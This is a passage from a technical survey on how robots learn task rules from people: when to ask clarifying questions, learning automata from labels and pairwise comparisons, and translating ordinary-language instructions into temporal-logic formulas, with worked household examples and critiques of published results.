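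Some systems decide whether to ask based on uncertainty alone. The robot in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) asks when its uncertainty about the person's goal exceeds a penalty for interrupting. This penalty is high just after a question and then falls, which keeps the robot from asking too often. Uncertainty is a reasonable guide when the possible goals are different dishes, since cooking one usually means not cooking another. Applied to the table above, though, the rule would favour asking in the two situations where the answer doesn't affect the reward.

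*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's unreliable confidence scores into a set of options that contains a correct one in at least a chosen share of cases. The robot acts if the set has one option, asks if it has several, and requests physical help if the only option left is "none of the above". *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same method earlier, while translating an instruction into a formula, so that the planner receives only one formula. A second language model settles many of the doubtful choices, which in one comparison reduced the share of formulas that needed a person's help from 36.5% to 4%.

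Unlike the value-of-information rule, conformal prediction doesn't require accurate probabilities. But it needs labeled examples from the same kind of situation, and it doesn't account for how bad a mistake would be, so a robot may ask which of two options the person wants when either would have been fine.

### When the answer may be wrong

A question is worth less if the answer is unreliable, and sometimes it is worth nothing. When the two conflicting orders have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the teacher is wrong 10% of the time, following the answer raises the robot's chance of success from 80% to 90% and its expected reward from 0.6 to 0.8. The question is then worth 0.2, instead of the 0.4 it would be worth if the teacher were always right. If the teacher is wrong 20% of the time, the question is worth nothing, because the answer is no more reliable than the robot's own guess.

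Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, calculate the point at which a robot should ask why an attempt has failed. Each possible cause has its own repair. Measured in units of one retry, a correct repair costs 1, a wrong one costs 10 plus the retry, and a question costs 3. The person gives the right cause 80% of the time, a wrong one 5% of the time, and an unhelpful reply such as "hard to say from here" otherwise. If p is the probability that the robot's own diagnosis is right, the expected costs are

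acting: p + 11(1 − p) = 11 − 10p

asking: 3 + 0.8 + 0.15(11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p.

The robot should ask a question when p is below about 0.59. At p = 0.4, acting costs 7.0 and asking costs 5.4. At p = 0.8, acting costs 3.0 and asking costs 4.8. The threshold rises to 0.82 if a question costs 1 and falls to 0.24 if it costs 6. If a question costs 10, the robot should never ask.

They then gave this choice to six open vision-language models in simulation. How often the models asked did not follow a fourfold change in the cost of a question, and their stated confidence did not indicate whether they were right. On camera images alone, no model diagnosed failures better than always guessing the most common cause. The four models with enough data were right 70–81% of the time when they asked the scripted person. Pathak and Krishna conclude that the decision to ask should depend on a model's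 measured accuracy and the stated costs. A designer could do the same for a specification learner by checking how often its most probable executions are acceptable.

Asking a person was also not always the best way to get information. When an object slipped out of the gripper, a classifier could identify the cause 99% of the time from the robot's force sensors and about 55% of the time from images. Sensors can replace the teacher in resolving uncertainty about what happened, but not about the rule.

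### Tests in household tasks

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the value-of-information rule to requests in ordinary language. Its system, REVOIR, uses a language model to list what the user might want, simulate the user's answers and estimate how good the resulting actions would be. In simulated cooking tasks, users had hidden preferences such as "use non-dairy milk" or "serve beverages first". When REVOIR had examples of other users to learn from, it satisfied 56–59% of the preferences and asked about a fifth as many questions as a model trained specially to ask clarifying questions, which satisfied 44%. REVOIR also did about 6 points better than a system that always asked.

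In a separate question-answering test, the simulated users could correct a bad answer afterwards. REVOIR then asked fewer questions and needed less clarification in total, while the other methods needed more, because acting had become an easy way for REVOIR to find out what the user wanted. A household robot could use the same reasoning when a mistake is easy to undo, such as putting a bowl in the wrong place, but not when it is hard to undo, such as serving soup by mistake.

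REVOIR asks all its questions before it starts on a household task, and it looks only one question ahead, so it can stop asking too early. With the conflicting orders and a 20% error rate, one answer is worth nothing. But if two household members answer independently and the robot departs from its first guess only when both contradict it, its chance of success rises from 80% to 89.6%. The pair of answers is worth 0.19, but a robot that evaluates only the next question would miss this. Planning over whole sequences of questions and actions would solve the problem, but Nguyen-Hien and colleagues consider an exact solution computationally intractable.

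A robot can also keep working while it waits for a reply. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies agents whose tasks compete for one person's attention, and lets them continue working after they ask. A table-setting robot could place the pieces whose order isn't in doubt. It could also postpone the question until the doubt affects its next step, much as the robot in *TATIC* (2026) considers asking only when the history of the task leaves two possible next targets. With candidates 1 and 2 and a clean plate at hand, the doubt never affects the next step.

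## Asking which of two executions is better

Most of the questions so far asked the teacher to judge one execution. In a preference query, the robot shows two executions and asks which is better. People may find this easier when they have no firm rule in mind. For example, a household may hesitate to call setting the table bowl first unacceptable, but still be sure that it prefers plate first.

Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries*, use both kinds of question to learn automata. (The first author is Ameesh Shah, a different researcher from the Shahs behind the table-setting studies.)

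### Are comparisons more reliable than labels?

They argue in part that people make fewer mistakes when comparing executions than when labeling them. They cite three studies for this, but none tested yes-or-no labels.

Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, call preferences more accurate but less informative than demonstrations. Ameesh Shah and colleagues repeat the sentence with "membership queries" in place of "demonstrations". In the 2019 study, 15 people trained a real robot arm to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, using one system that learned from five demonstrations and another that learned from one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Most preferred the system with comparisons and thought its robot did better, but they did not rate it as significantly easier to use. Many had trouble steering the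 arm from a keyboard, which spoils a demonstration but would not affect a label. One participant found it hard to understand what the comparisons were about.

The other two studies tested comparisons against rating scales. In *Beyond Likert ratings*, Burton, Burton and colleagues (2021) asked 73 young children and 72 adults to judge how trustworthy 30 faces looked, in two sessions. Some rated each face from 1 to 5, while others picked the most and least trustworthy face from sets of five. In both age groups, the people who picked from sets were more consistent between sessions. However, each face appeared in five sets and received only one rating, so averaging may explain some of the difference. When the researchers averaged the adults' judgments, the rating scale was slightly more reliable (0.98 against 0.95).

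In *Pairwise Comparison Versus Likert Scale for Biomedical Image Assessment* (2015), readers judged the sharpness of blurred copies of a chest X-ray. Agreement with the true sharpness was 1.0 for comparisons, 0.99 for ranked ratings and 0.83 for ordinary ratings. In a newer study of CT scans, *How subjective CT image quality assessment becomes surprisingly reliable*, comparisons raised the agreement among six doctors from 0.665 to 0.785 on scans that varied widely in quality, although the confidence intervals overlap.

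Rating scales are hard to use consistently because people have to remember what they meant by a 4. Labels may have a milder version of this problem, since a teacher can become stricter or more lenient over a session. But comparing executions is also harder than comparing two images, such as X-rays, side by side, because the teacher has to watch both executions and remember the order of events in each. These studies therefore don't show that people compare executions more reliably than they label them. The experiments on automata below don't test this either, because they all used simulated teachers or generated data.

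### What the learner can conclude from a comparison

Ameesh Shah and colleagues connect comparisons to labels with one assumption, which is that the teacher never prefers an unacceptable trace to an acceptable one. They call such preferences membership-respecting. Let φ(x) be 1 if the rule φ accepts trace x and 0 if it rejects it. Then

if y is at least as good as x, φ(x) ≤ φ(y).

The teacher can prefer either trace, call them equally good, or say that they can't be compared. A strict preference rules out only one of the four possible combinations of labels, the one in which the worse trace is acceptable and the better one isn't. If the teacher calls the traces equally good, they must have the same label. If the teacher can't compare them, the learner learns nothing.

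A comparison works best when each candidate accepts a trace that the other rejects. Suppose one candidate requires the plate before the bowl and the other requires the bowl before the plate. If the teacher prefers "plate, bowl" to "bowl, plate", that answer eliminates the second candidate, and the opposite preference eliminates the first. If the teacher calls the two traces equally good, that eliminates both candidates.

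Candidates 1 and 2 are harder to separate because candidate 2 accepts everything that candidate 1 accepts. (Both forbid the fork and require a bowl, and candidate 1 also requires a plate first.)

| Which is better? | Teacher's answer | Eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| "plate, bowl" or "bowl, plate" | the first | neither |
| "plate, bowl" or "bowl, plate" | the second, or equally good | candidate 1 |
| "bowl, plate" or "plate, fork, bowl" | the first | neither |
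| "bowl, plate" or "plate, fork, bowl" | the second, or equally good | candidate 2 |

If the teacher chooses the first trace both times, the learner has the complete ranking. "Plate, bowl" is best, "bowl, plate" is second and the trace with the fork is worst. Both candidates fit this ranking and differ only in whether "bowl, plate" is acceptable, so one label for that trace shows which candidate is correct.

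Comparisons can never eliminate a rule that accepts every execution or one that accepts none, because neither rule treats two executions differently. But a ranking reduces the number of labels the learner needs. If the teacher has ranked 100 executions, the learner can ask for the label of the middle one, discard the half that the answer settles, and repeat. It finds the boundary between accepted and rejected executions after at most seven labels. However, ranking 100 executions completely can take more than 500 comparisons.

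The assumption may also fail with real people. Someone who judges by overall impression might prefer a neat table laid in the wrong order to a messy one laid in the right order. The learner would then discard the correct rule, unless it detected a contradiction and dropped the answer.

### Choosing between a label and a comparison

The designer first sets a price for each kind of question. The total cost is

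a × (number of labels) + b × (number of comparisons).

A SAT solver finds automata that fit all the labels and preferences so far, starting with the smallest. The learner then chooses its next question as follows:

1. Take two automata that fit, and find up to four traces that tell them apart.
2. Among these traces, find the best one to ask for a label and the best pair to compare, judging each question by how many candidates would remain after the least helpful answer.
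3. Have two "advisers", which are simple scoring rules, evaluate the two questions.
4. Choose an adviser at random, favouring the one with the better record, and then choose a question at random, favouring the one that this adviser scores better.

The score is a loss, so lower is better. It is the effort the question takes, divided by the effort of the more demanding kind of question, and multiplied by the share of candidates that remain afterwards. The pessimistic adviser uses the loss from the least helpful answer, excluding "can't compare", which never eliminates any candidates. The historical adviser uses the average loss of past questions of the same kind. If the teacher keeps failing to compare traces, this adviser starts to recommend asking for labels. The method for weighing the advisers guarantees a total loss not much higher than that of following the better one throughout.

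When query costs differ greatly, the loss can favor a query that eliminates no candidates. Suppose a label has a cost of 4 and a comparison has a cost of 1, which become 1 and 0.25 after dividing by 4. A label that halves the number of candidates has a loss of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, while a comparison that eliminates none has a loss of 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. The learner will therefore tend to choose the comparison.

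### How many labels the comparisons saved

In the first experiment, a robot already knew that it had to avoid lava and reach a charging point. It had to learn to visit a dryer before charging if it got wet. The simulated teacher used a random membership-respecting ranking that left about a tenth of the pairs incomparable. When labels were weighted more heavily relative to comparisons, the learner asked for fewer labels and about two more comparisons for each label it avoided. L* needed 11 labels and two equivalence queries for the same task. The new learner needed fewer than 11 labels once a label was weighted four times as heavily as a comparison, but it still needed two equivalence queries.

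The second experiment used the Tomita languages, a common benchmark of seven small automata. Here the simulated teacher's ranking was designed to be informative. For example, the teacher preferred whichever of two unacceptable traces took longer to go irreparably wrong. The table gives the average number of questions when a label costs 8 and a comparison costs 1, and the total cost these averages imply. It leaves out equivalence queries, which were the same for both methods.

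| Language | Labels only | Mixed: labels | Mixed: comparisons | Cost, labels only | Cost, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 28.8 | 27.8 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 56.0 | 36.1 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 15.9 | 58.4 | 37.5 |
| 4 | 16.6 | 6.8 | 84.3 | 132.8 | 138.7 |
| 5 | 11.4 | 4.2 | 9.1 | 91.2 | 42.7 |
| 6 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 4.1 | 53.6 | 47.3 |
| 7 | 18.7 | 12.2 | 78.7 | 149.6 | 176.3 |

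Mixing label and comparison questions cost less for five of the seven languages, but more for the two that needed the most labels. When a label cost only twice as much as a comparison, mixing cost less for two languages, and when the two cost the same, it cost less for none. Part of the reason may be that the loss function tends to favor cheap but useless comparisons.

Saving each label also took more comparisons for larger automata of one type. Language 4 forbids more than two zeros in a row, and Ameesh Shah and colleagues extended it to longer runs. For the version with six states, raising the weight of a label from 1 to 8 saved about 9 labels and added 184 comparisons.

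It is hard to see why a label would take a person eight times as much effort as a comparison. Watching two executions takes longer than watching one, so a comparison should usually take longer than a label. Labels would have to be much less reliable than comparisons to justify that ratio, and the studies of faces and X-rays don't show that they are.

### REMAP: learning a reward machine without membership queries

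*Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) adapts L* by replacing all its membership queries with comparisons. The resulting algorithm, REMAP, learns automata in which each state has a value from a known, ordered list, such as rewards of 0 and 1, or "safe", "risky" and "dangerous". It can then convert the learned automaton into a reward machine.

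REMAP assumes that the teacher prefers the trace with the higher value and calls two traces equally good if they have the same value. This is stricter than a membership-respecting preference because, if the only values are "acceptable" and "unacceptable", all acceptable traces must be equally good. A household that accepts a table set bowl-first but prefers one set plate-first would need three values.

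Like L*, REMAP fills in a table of histories and continuations, but it doesn't know the verdicts. It gives every trace its own variable and merges the variables of traces that the teacher calls equally good. For the lenient plate-and-bowl rule, the first four entries look like this:

| Trace | Entry in L* | Entry in REMAP |
|---|---|---|
| empty trace | accept | u |
| plate | accept | u |
| bowl | reject | v |
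| other | accept | u |

REMAP also records the constraint u > v. This is enough to check whether the table is closed and consistent, because both checks only require knowing which rows match. REMAP then proceeds like L* and reaches the same two-state automaton, with u and v in place of the verdicts.

A constraint solver then looks for values that satisfy all the constraints. If the possible values are 0 and 1, u must be 1 and v must be 0. If they are 0, 1 and 2, there are three solutions and the solver picks one. REMAP then presents the finished automaton to the teacher in an equivalence query. If the automaton is wrong, the teacher must give a counterexample and its correct value. The learner gets actual values this way because comparisons alone can't always determine them.

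Hsiung and colleagues prove that every counterexample reveals either a missing state or the correct value of one of the variables. If the smallest correct automaton has n states and there are r possible values, REMAP therefore needs at most n + r − 1 equivalence queries, which is four for the plate-and-bowl rule. If the teacher is consistent, REMAP always ends with the smallest correct automaton.

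REMAP sorts the traces in its table, so the number of comparisons grows slightly faster than the number of traces, N. In the experiments, it made about 0.2114 · N · ln N comparisons. For 1,000 traces, that is about 1,460 comparisons, whereas L* would need 1,000 labels. Full sorting seems unnecessary when there are only a few values, because the learner could compare each new trace with one trace of each value found so far. With two values, one comparison per new trace is enough, so the 22 traces of the plate-and-bowl example would take 21 comparisons.

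The tests covered 14 tasks, such as delivering coffee and mail in an office or collecting materials to build tools, in two simulated worlds. With exact equivalence queries, REMAP always found the correct reward machine. When the simulated teacher checked proposals on random traces instead, the share of correct machines approached 100% as the number of traces grew. A human teacher doing these checks would again have to label traces.

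Human teachers would cause two other problems. If someone mistakenly calls an acceptable and an unacceptable trace equally good, REMAP merges the groups containing them, so one mistake can affect much of the table. Hsiung and colleagues leave inconsistent answers to future work. REMAP also values a trace by its last step alone, whereas a person would more naturally compare what the two executions achieved in total. In Hsiung and colleagues' worked example, a trace that ends with the rewarded event is worth 1, and the same trace with one more event is worth 0.

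A follow-up, *Learning Quantitative Automata Modulo Theories* (Hsiung, Chaudhuri and Biswas, 2024), allows an execution's value to be the sum or product of its steps' values, or a sum in which later steps count for less. This makes comparisons harder to interpret because two executions can reach the same value in different ways. The learner has to guess which values are equal and backtrack when a guess leads to a contradiction. It still finds the smallest correct automaton, but searching all the possibilities takes a lot of computation.

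### Learning a ranking of goals

A rule that only accepts or rejects executions gives a robot no guidance when it can't do what the person wants most. Rahmani and Fu (2025), in *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, therefore learn a ranking of goals instead of a single line between acceptable and unacceptable. In their example, a robot bee with a limited battery pollinates a garden. Its supervisor distinguishes four outcomes:

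- Best: tulips first, then at least one other kind of flower.
- In between: two kinds of flower, starting with daisies or orchids.
- Also in between: only tulips.
- Worst: nothing, or only daisies, or only orchids.

The supervisor can't say which of the two middle outcomes is better. A preference automaton represents this by giving each state a rank and allowing some ranks to be incomparable. The learner has to discover both the goals and their order.

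Its input is a fixed set of compared traces. For each pair, the person prefers one, finds them equally good or can't compare them. Unlike in the method of Ameesh Shah and colleagues, the last answer is informative, because traces that can't be compared must have different ranks. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Group the traces that are equally good, including those linked through other traces.
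2. Order the groups by the strict preferences and whatever follows from them. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
3. Arrange the traces in a tree in which traces with the same beginning share a branch. This tree is an automaton, but usually a very large one.
4. Go through its states in order and try to merge each with an earlier one. Undo the merge if it would put traces of different ranks in the same state.

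Rahmani and Fu prove that deciding whether an automaton of a given size fits a set of comparisons is NP-complete, so there is probably no fast method that finds the smallest one for every set. But their algorithm is fast, and it finds exactly the right automaton if the set is rich enough. Roughly, the traces must cover every transition and reach every state. The set must also contain, for any two states that differ, a continuation that leads to different ranks, and the comparisons must determine how all the traces rank against each other.

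To test this, they generated random traces for the bee and compared each with a third or a half of the others, using the true preferences. The table shows how many of ten samples produced the correct automaton.

| Traces per sample | Compared with a third | Compared with half |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 3 | 3 |
| 200 | 6 | 9 |
| 300 | 3 | 7 |
| 400 | 4 | 10 |
| 700 | 9 | 10 |

More traces did not always help, because a larger sample also has more pairs to put in order. With 200 traces, comparing each with half of the others takes at least 10,000 comparisons, far too many for a person. A learner that chose its own questions could use far fewer. The bee's supervisor has only four ranks, so once the learner has an example of each, it can place a new trace with at most four comparisons, or about 800 for all 200. Rahmani and Fu leave this active learning to future work.

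## Questions and answers in ordinary language

People usually state a task in a sentence, and a learner can ask about whatever the sentence leaves open. Take "After the plate, place the bowl and the fork". The "and" may allow either order, or it may mean "and then", as in "wash the pan and put it away". The two readings are:

- Either order: (¬bowl U plate) ∧ (¬fork U plate) ∧ F bowl ∧ F fork
- Bowl first: (¬bowl U plate) ∧ (¬fork U bowl) ∧ F fork

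| Trace | Either order | Bowl first |
|---|---|---|
| plate, bowl, fork | accepts | accepts |
| plate, fork, bowl | accepts | rejects |
| fork, plate, bowl | rejects | rejects |

Only the middle trace distinguishes the sentence's two readings. The robot can show that execution and ask whether it is acceptable, or it can ask in words whether the fork has to come after the bowl. Either way, it first has to notice that the sentence is ambiguous.

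### Early systems

In *Active Robot Learning for Temporal Task Models*, Racca and Kyrki (2018) built a robot that asks people in ordinary language how they like a task done. They compared their method and two variants of it with passive learning, and ran a usability study with 18 people. They concluded that a robot that actively chooses its questions can learn these preferences from non-experts. Later work in the same project studied how the choice of questions affects the robot's and the user's performance, as described on Aalto University's page *Teacher-Learner Interaction for Active Learning Robots*. As with comparisons, though, knowing how someone likes a task done does not show what they would reject.

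Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar (2020), in *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language*, combined a description with a demonstration. Their tool, LtlTalk, controls a simulated robot that moves around a grid and picks up coloured shapes. When the tool can't interpret a command, it learns the meaning in three steps:

1. The user steers the robot through one example. The tool assumes that the user stopped as soon as the task was done, so it treats every shorter beginning of the example as unacceptable.
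2. A solver finds up to five short formulas that fit, favouring those whose parts resemble words in the command.
3. The tool takes the two best candidates, constructs a situation in which they disagree, and shows the robot acting in it. The user says whether that is what they meant. This continues until one candidate is left.

For "take one red item from (7, 4)", the candidate formulas include taking any one item and taking every red item. The right formula remains after the user rejects an execution in which the robot takes a green triangle and then accepts one in which it takes one of two red items.

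Gavran and colleagues ran the tool five times on each of ten commands, using target formulas instead of recruited users. It found the target in 38 of the 50 runs and asked 2.4 questions on average. Before the questions, the target was the top candidate in only 15 runs. The tool found the target in 9 runs without help from the wording of the command, and in 16 without the assumption about where the user stopped. But under that assumption, someone who finishes by putting out an optional napkin would teach the robot that the napkin is compulsory.

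One of the failures involved "and". The command was "get one item from (1, 2) and one from (3, 1)", and the target formula allowed either order. That formula was too long for the size limit, but raising the limit didn't help. The tool still learned that the first item must come before the second, because this shorter formula also fitted the example. Showing executions can only distinguish between the readings on the list, and here the right one was missing. A second example solved the problem.

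LtlTalk also applies what it learns to other commands of the same form, such as "take every triangle item from (4, 0)", so a misread "and" could affect new commands. Users can still vote down a bad interpretation, because the tool offers a ranked list of executions for each later command.

*Interactive Learning from Natural Language and Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (Mohammadinejad, Thomason and Deshmukh, 2022) presents DialogueSTL, a system that asks more of its questions in words. It splits a command into phrases, matches each phrase with a proposition or an operator, and lists formulas that combine them. It can ask about the order of the tasks, time limits, and missing details such as which object to pick up. If the meaning of a phrase is unclear, it asks the user to rephrase it. The user's demonstrations then help it choose among the remaining formulas.

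For "turn on the lamp and pick up the cube", DialogueSTL asks whether the two tasks should run in sequence. A "yes" removes six of its nine candidates. Mohammadinejad and colleagues suggest that the system could instead ask whether "turn on the lamp and then pick up the cube" is acceptable, and remove the same six after a "yes". But someone who doesn't care about the order would also say yes. Asking whether the robot may pick up the cube first would distinguish that person from someone who wants the lamp on first.

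DialogueSTL was tested on paraphrases of ten commands, and a program that knew the correct formula answered its questions. The system found exactly that formula in 71–100% of cases, depending on the command, after an average of one to three questions. Its success rate was below 80% for three of the four commands about sequences.

### Letting the user edit the translation

*nl2spec* (2023) lets the user repair the translation directly. A language model pairs parts of the sentence with fragments of the formula, for instance "after the plate, place the bowl" with ¬bowl U plate. The user can add, change or delete these pairs without rewriting the whole formula. The developers concluded from a user study that people could use the tool efficiently to formalise ambiguous sentences.

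The tool does not detect when it needs help, so the user has to check every translation for mistakes. When Sundarsingh and colleagues switched off the editing, the tool translated 73% of 182 robot commands correctly. This indicates how many mistakes a user might have to find, though it is not a fair test of a tool designed around editing.

Finding them also requires reading at least small pieces of temporal logic. For people who can't, *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) considers a short explanation that links each phrase to a part of the formula, and a drawing of the formula as a timeline. The explanation comes from the language model, so it could repeat the model's misreading in more convincing words. A timeline generated from the formula should not have this problem.

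### Asking only when the translation is uncertain

ConformalNL2LTL, the system by Sundarsingh and colleagues that applies conformal prediction to translation, decides for itself when to involve the user. It builds the formula one piece at a time, where a piece is an operator or a proposition:

1. Ask a language model for the next piece ten times, discard invalid answers and merge answers that mean the same thing.
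2. Keep the answers that come up often enough to pass a threshold. If only one is left, add it to the formula.
3. If several are left, ask a second model in the same way and keep only the answers that both models support.
4. If there are still several, the user picks one. If none of them is right, the user stops the translation, which counts as a failure.

The system sets the threshold using instructions whose correct formulas are known. With 200 such instructions and a target of 95%, it chooses a threshold that the correct piece passes at every step, for both models, in at least 191 of the instructions. Sundarsingh and colleagues prove that the finished formula is then correct with a probability of at least 95%.

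The 95% guarantee is an average over instructions, so the rate may be lower for some kinds of sentence. It holds only if new instructions come from the same distribution as the 200 and the user always picks the correct piece when it is offered. The following table shows results for delivery and transport commands like those used to set the threshold, and for other commands, such as relaying messages or exploring a map.

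| Target | Correct, similar commands | Formulas needing the user | Correct, other commands | Formulas needing the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 79.5% | 3.5% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 80.5% | 4% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 84.5% | 6% |

On similar commands, the system's results were near or above the targets, and it asked very few questions. On dissimilar commands, it got 15–20% of the formulas wrong but still asked about only a few, mostly because the correct piece was missing from the answers it kept. A household that gave the robot an unfamiliar kind of task would therefore get more mistakes without many more questions to warn of them.

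The study reports no recruited users and makes the strong assumption that the user always chooses correctly. The user has to choose the next symbol in a half-finished formula. Most of the models' mistakes were misplaced brackets. For "Go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there", the correct formula is F(monument ∧ photo ∧ G monument), but the model wrote F(monument ∧ photo) ∧ G monument, which requires the robot to be at the monument from the start. Given how often people misread temporal formulas, many would probably miss this error.

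The models were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which newer models have since overtaken. Better models should misplace fewer brackets, but some commands will still be ambiguous. One command in the data was for the robot to stay out of region 5 until it reached street 4 "while delivering pass 4 from house 4 to office 1". The delivery may be a separate requirement, or the robot may have to make it after reaching the street. Sundarsingh and colleagues chose the first reading and counted the second as an error. They point out that another user might choose differently, and that the guarantee could then fail. The guarantee only covers agreement with the people who labeled the examples.

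Repeated sampling also measures only how much the model's interpretations vary. If the model interprets "the bowl and the fork" as "in either order" all ten times, the system detects no uncertainty and doesn't ask a question, even if the user meant "and then".

### Keeping every reading of a sentence

A grammar can find ambiguities that a confident language model misses. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues, 2026) uses a parser that returns up to 40 ways of grouping the words in a sentence. Fixed templates turn each grouping into a formula. The system merges formulas it recognises as equivalent and adds up their scores.

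Their main example is "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A". Leaving out the time limit, the two readings are:

- Avoid A only on the way to C: F B ∨ (F C ∧ G ¬A)
- Avoid A in any case: F (B ∨ C) ∧ G ¬A

A route that passes through A on its way to B satisfies the first formula and violates the second. The parser scores the two readings 0.68 and 0.32.

Fushimi and colleagues tested the method on 12 sentences, five of them ambiguous. It found all 14 readings of those five that they had identified by hand, and produced a single formula for each of the other sentences. ChatGPT, prompted to list the readings, found 11 of the 14. Its main mistake was to start the period of avoidance at the wrong time. The sample is small, and ChatGPT might have done better with a different prompt.

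The method has no users yet and does not involve asking questions. Its developers suggest showing people a route for each reading and letting them choose. That would often be unnecessary, because any route that satisfies the second formula also satisfies the first. The robot can take a route to B or C that avoids A, and needs to ask only if there is no such route or the detour is long.

The parser's scores are a poor guide to when a question matters. For an instruction to reach B and then C "while avoiding A", with a time limit for each, the parser gives a score of 0.99 to the reading in which the robot has to avoid A only after reaching B. If the robot asked only when the scores were close, it would not check whether it may cross A on the way to B. The score reflects how the parser groups words and doesn't account for how dangerous A is.

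The templates are also fixed, so the method finds ambiguities in how words group together but not in what a single word means. It addresses sentences such as "Place the fork and the bowl after the plate," where "after the plate" may apply to both the fork and the bowl or only to the bowl. Extra parses would not reveal that "and" might mean "and then."

### Asking about unclear requirements

Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ClarifySTL*, distinguish vague requirements from ambiguous ones. "Put the bowl out soon" is vague because it lacks a time limit. "After the plate, place the bowl and the fork" is ambiguous because it has more than one plausible meaning. Their system handles the two in turn:

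1. A language model trained on vague requirements checks for missing times, missing numbers and unclear conditions. If it finds any, a second model asks the user for the missing information and rewrites the requirement. This repeats until the first model finds nothing more.
2. A classifier trained on pairs of clear and ambiguous sentences checks for ambiguity. If it finds any, a language model generates several formulas, translates them back into English, compares the descriptions and asks about the difference. This step can also repeat.
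3. A translation model turns the clarified requirement into a formula.

Translating the candidate formulas back into English helped GPT-4o ask better questions. Evaluators judged that 94.6% of its questions identified the real ambiguity when it compared the English descriptions, but only 67.1% did when it compared the formulas directly.

The classifier also does not depend on the translator being uncertain. On the test set made for this study, it correctly classified 93% of sentences as ambiguous or unambiguous, compared with 72% for three computer science students and at most 55% for general-purpose language models. But GPT-4o created the ambiguous sentences by rewriting clear ones, and the classifier was trained on sentences made the same way. Ordinary speech may be ambiguous in ways that the training data did not cover.

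Ten people, all graduate students or researchers with at least three years' experience of STL, answered the system's questions. They were clarifying requirements from two benchmarks, DeepSTL and STL-DivEn, rather than tasks of their own. Both benchmarks consist largely of generated requirements. The table shows how often the resulting formulas gave the same verdict as the reference formulas on sampled signals. KGST is an earlier translator trained for STL.

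| Method | DeepSTL | STL-DivEn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, no questions | 58.4% | 71.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, asking questions | 63.2% | 69.5% |
| KGST, no questions | 70.3% | 73.6% |
| ClarifySTL | 82.7% | 84.9% |

ClarifySTL did clearly better than KGST, and its specialised questions meant it needed fewer rounds. When Fang and colleagues replaced the part that asks about vagueness with a general prompt, the average number of rounds per requirement rose from 3.7 to 6.5. But asking questions did not always help. When the five general-purpose models in the comparison could ask, they all improved on DeepSTL, by 4.5 to 6.6 percentage points, but got worse on STL-DivEn, by 1.8 to 3.6 points. Apparently, a poorly chosen question can lead to a worse result than not asking.

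Even experts' answers left some room for interpretation. When two participants clarified the same requirement, the resulting formulas matched 87% of the time.

The worked example in the paper shows that a clear answer can also get lost. The requirement is that if signal x₁ exceeds 0.2 between seconds 10 and 150, signal x₂ "will decrease for the next 30 seconds". The system asks how much x₂ should decrease, and the user answers 0.5. It then asks when the 30 seconds begin, and the user says the first time x₁ exceeds 0.2. The rewritten English sentence says exactly that, but the final formula is

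F[10,150](x₁ > 0.2) → G[0,30](x₂ < 0.5).

The interval after G counts from the start of the execution, so the 30 seconds begin at time 0. If x₁ first exceeds 0.2 after 100 seconds, the user wants a decrease between seconds 100 and 130, but the formula checks seconds 0 to 30. The formula also requires x₂ to be below 0.5, not to decrease by 0.5. The system has produced the wrong rule even though the user answered both questions clearly and approved a correct sentence.

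### Asking about the words or showing an execution

Showing the user one execution would have exposed that error. Suppose x₁ crosses the limit at 100 seconds and x₂ stays low for the first 30 seconds but rises after the crossing. The formula accepts this signal, but the user would reject it. Unlike a question about the wording, which checks whether the system has understood the sentence, an execution checks the formula that the robot will follow.

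The lamp and the cube give a subtler example. After the user says that the tasks should run in sequence, DialogueSTL produces, apart from time limits,

F(lamp on ∧ F cube in hand).

Suppose the robot picks up the cube in the dark and then turns on the lamp while still holding it. At that moment the lamp is on and the cube is in its hand, so the formula accepts the execution. "And then" would have worked if both propositions had described brief events, but being in the robot's hand is a state that lasts. The rule should be written as ¬cube in hand U lamp on. A user who had answered every question correctly would have no reason to suspect a problem until they saw the robot feeling for the cube in the dark.

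Words have advantages too. "The cutlery can go down whenever you like" settles the order of the fork, knife and spoon in one answer, which might take several labels. The user can also state a requirement that is missing from every candidate, as in LtlTalk's failure with "and", where choosing among the listed formulas could not have led to the right one. And the user can explain why an execution was wrong, which a bare "no" does not reveal.

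The two kinds of question therefore work best together. For the plate sentence, the robot could ask whether the fork has to wait for the bowl and translate the answer. It could then show the execution "plate, fork, bowl" and ask whether it is acceptable. If the user said that the fork has to wait but accepts this execution, either the translation is wrong or "has to" meant "usually does". Keeping both formulas would then be safer than trusting either answer. Roy and Huang's learner can similarly use a hint to rank formulas without excluding any.

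The check works only if the robot shows a distinguishing trace. A program can find one when the rival reading is on the list. For errors like the one in ClarifySTL, the rival could be a second translation of the clarified sentence, although both translations may contain the same mistake.

There is little evidence on how well this would work for ordinary users. LtlTalk's questions about executions raised its number of successful runs from 15 to 38, but no recruited users answered them. ClarifySTL had real participants, but they were experts answering questions about words. None of these systems asked the same people both kinds of question. The closest test is the PICK study, in which crowdworkers chose between formal versions of a rule by judging examples.

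## What a correction says about the task

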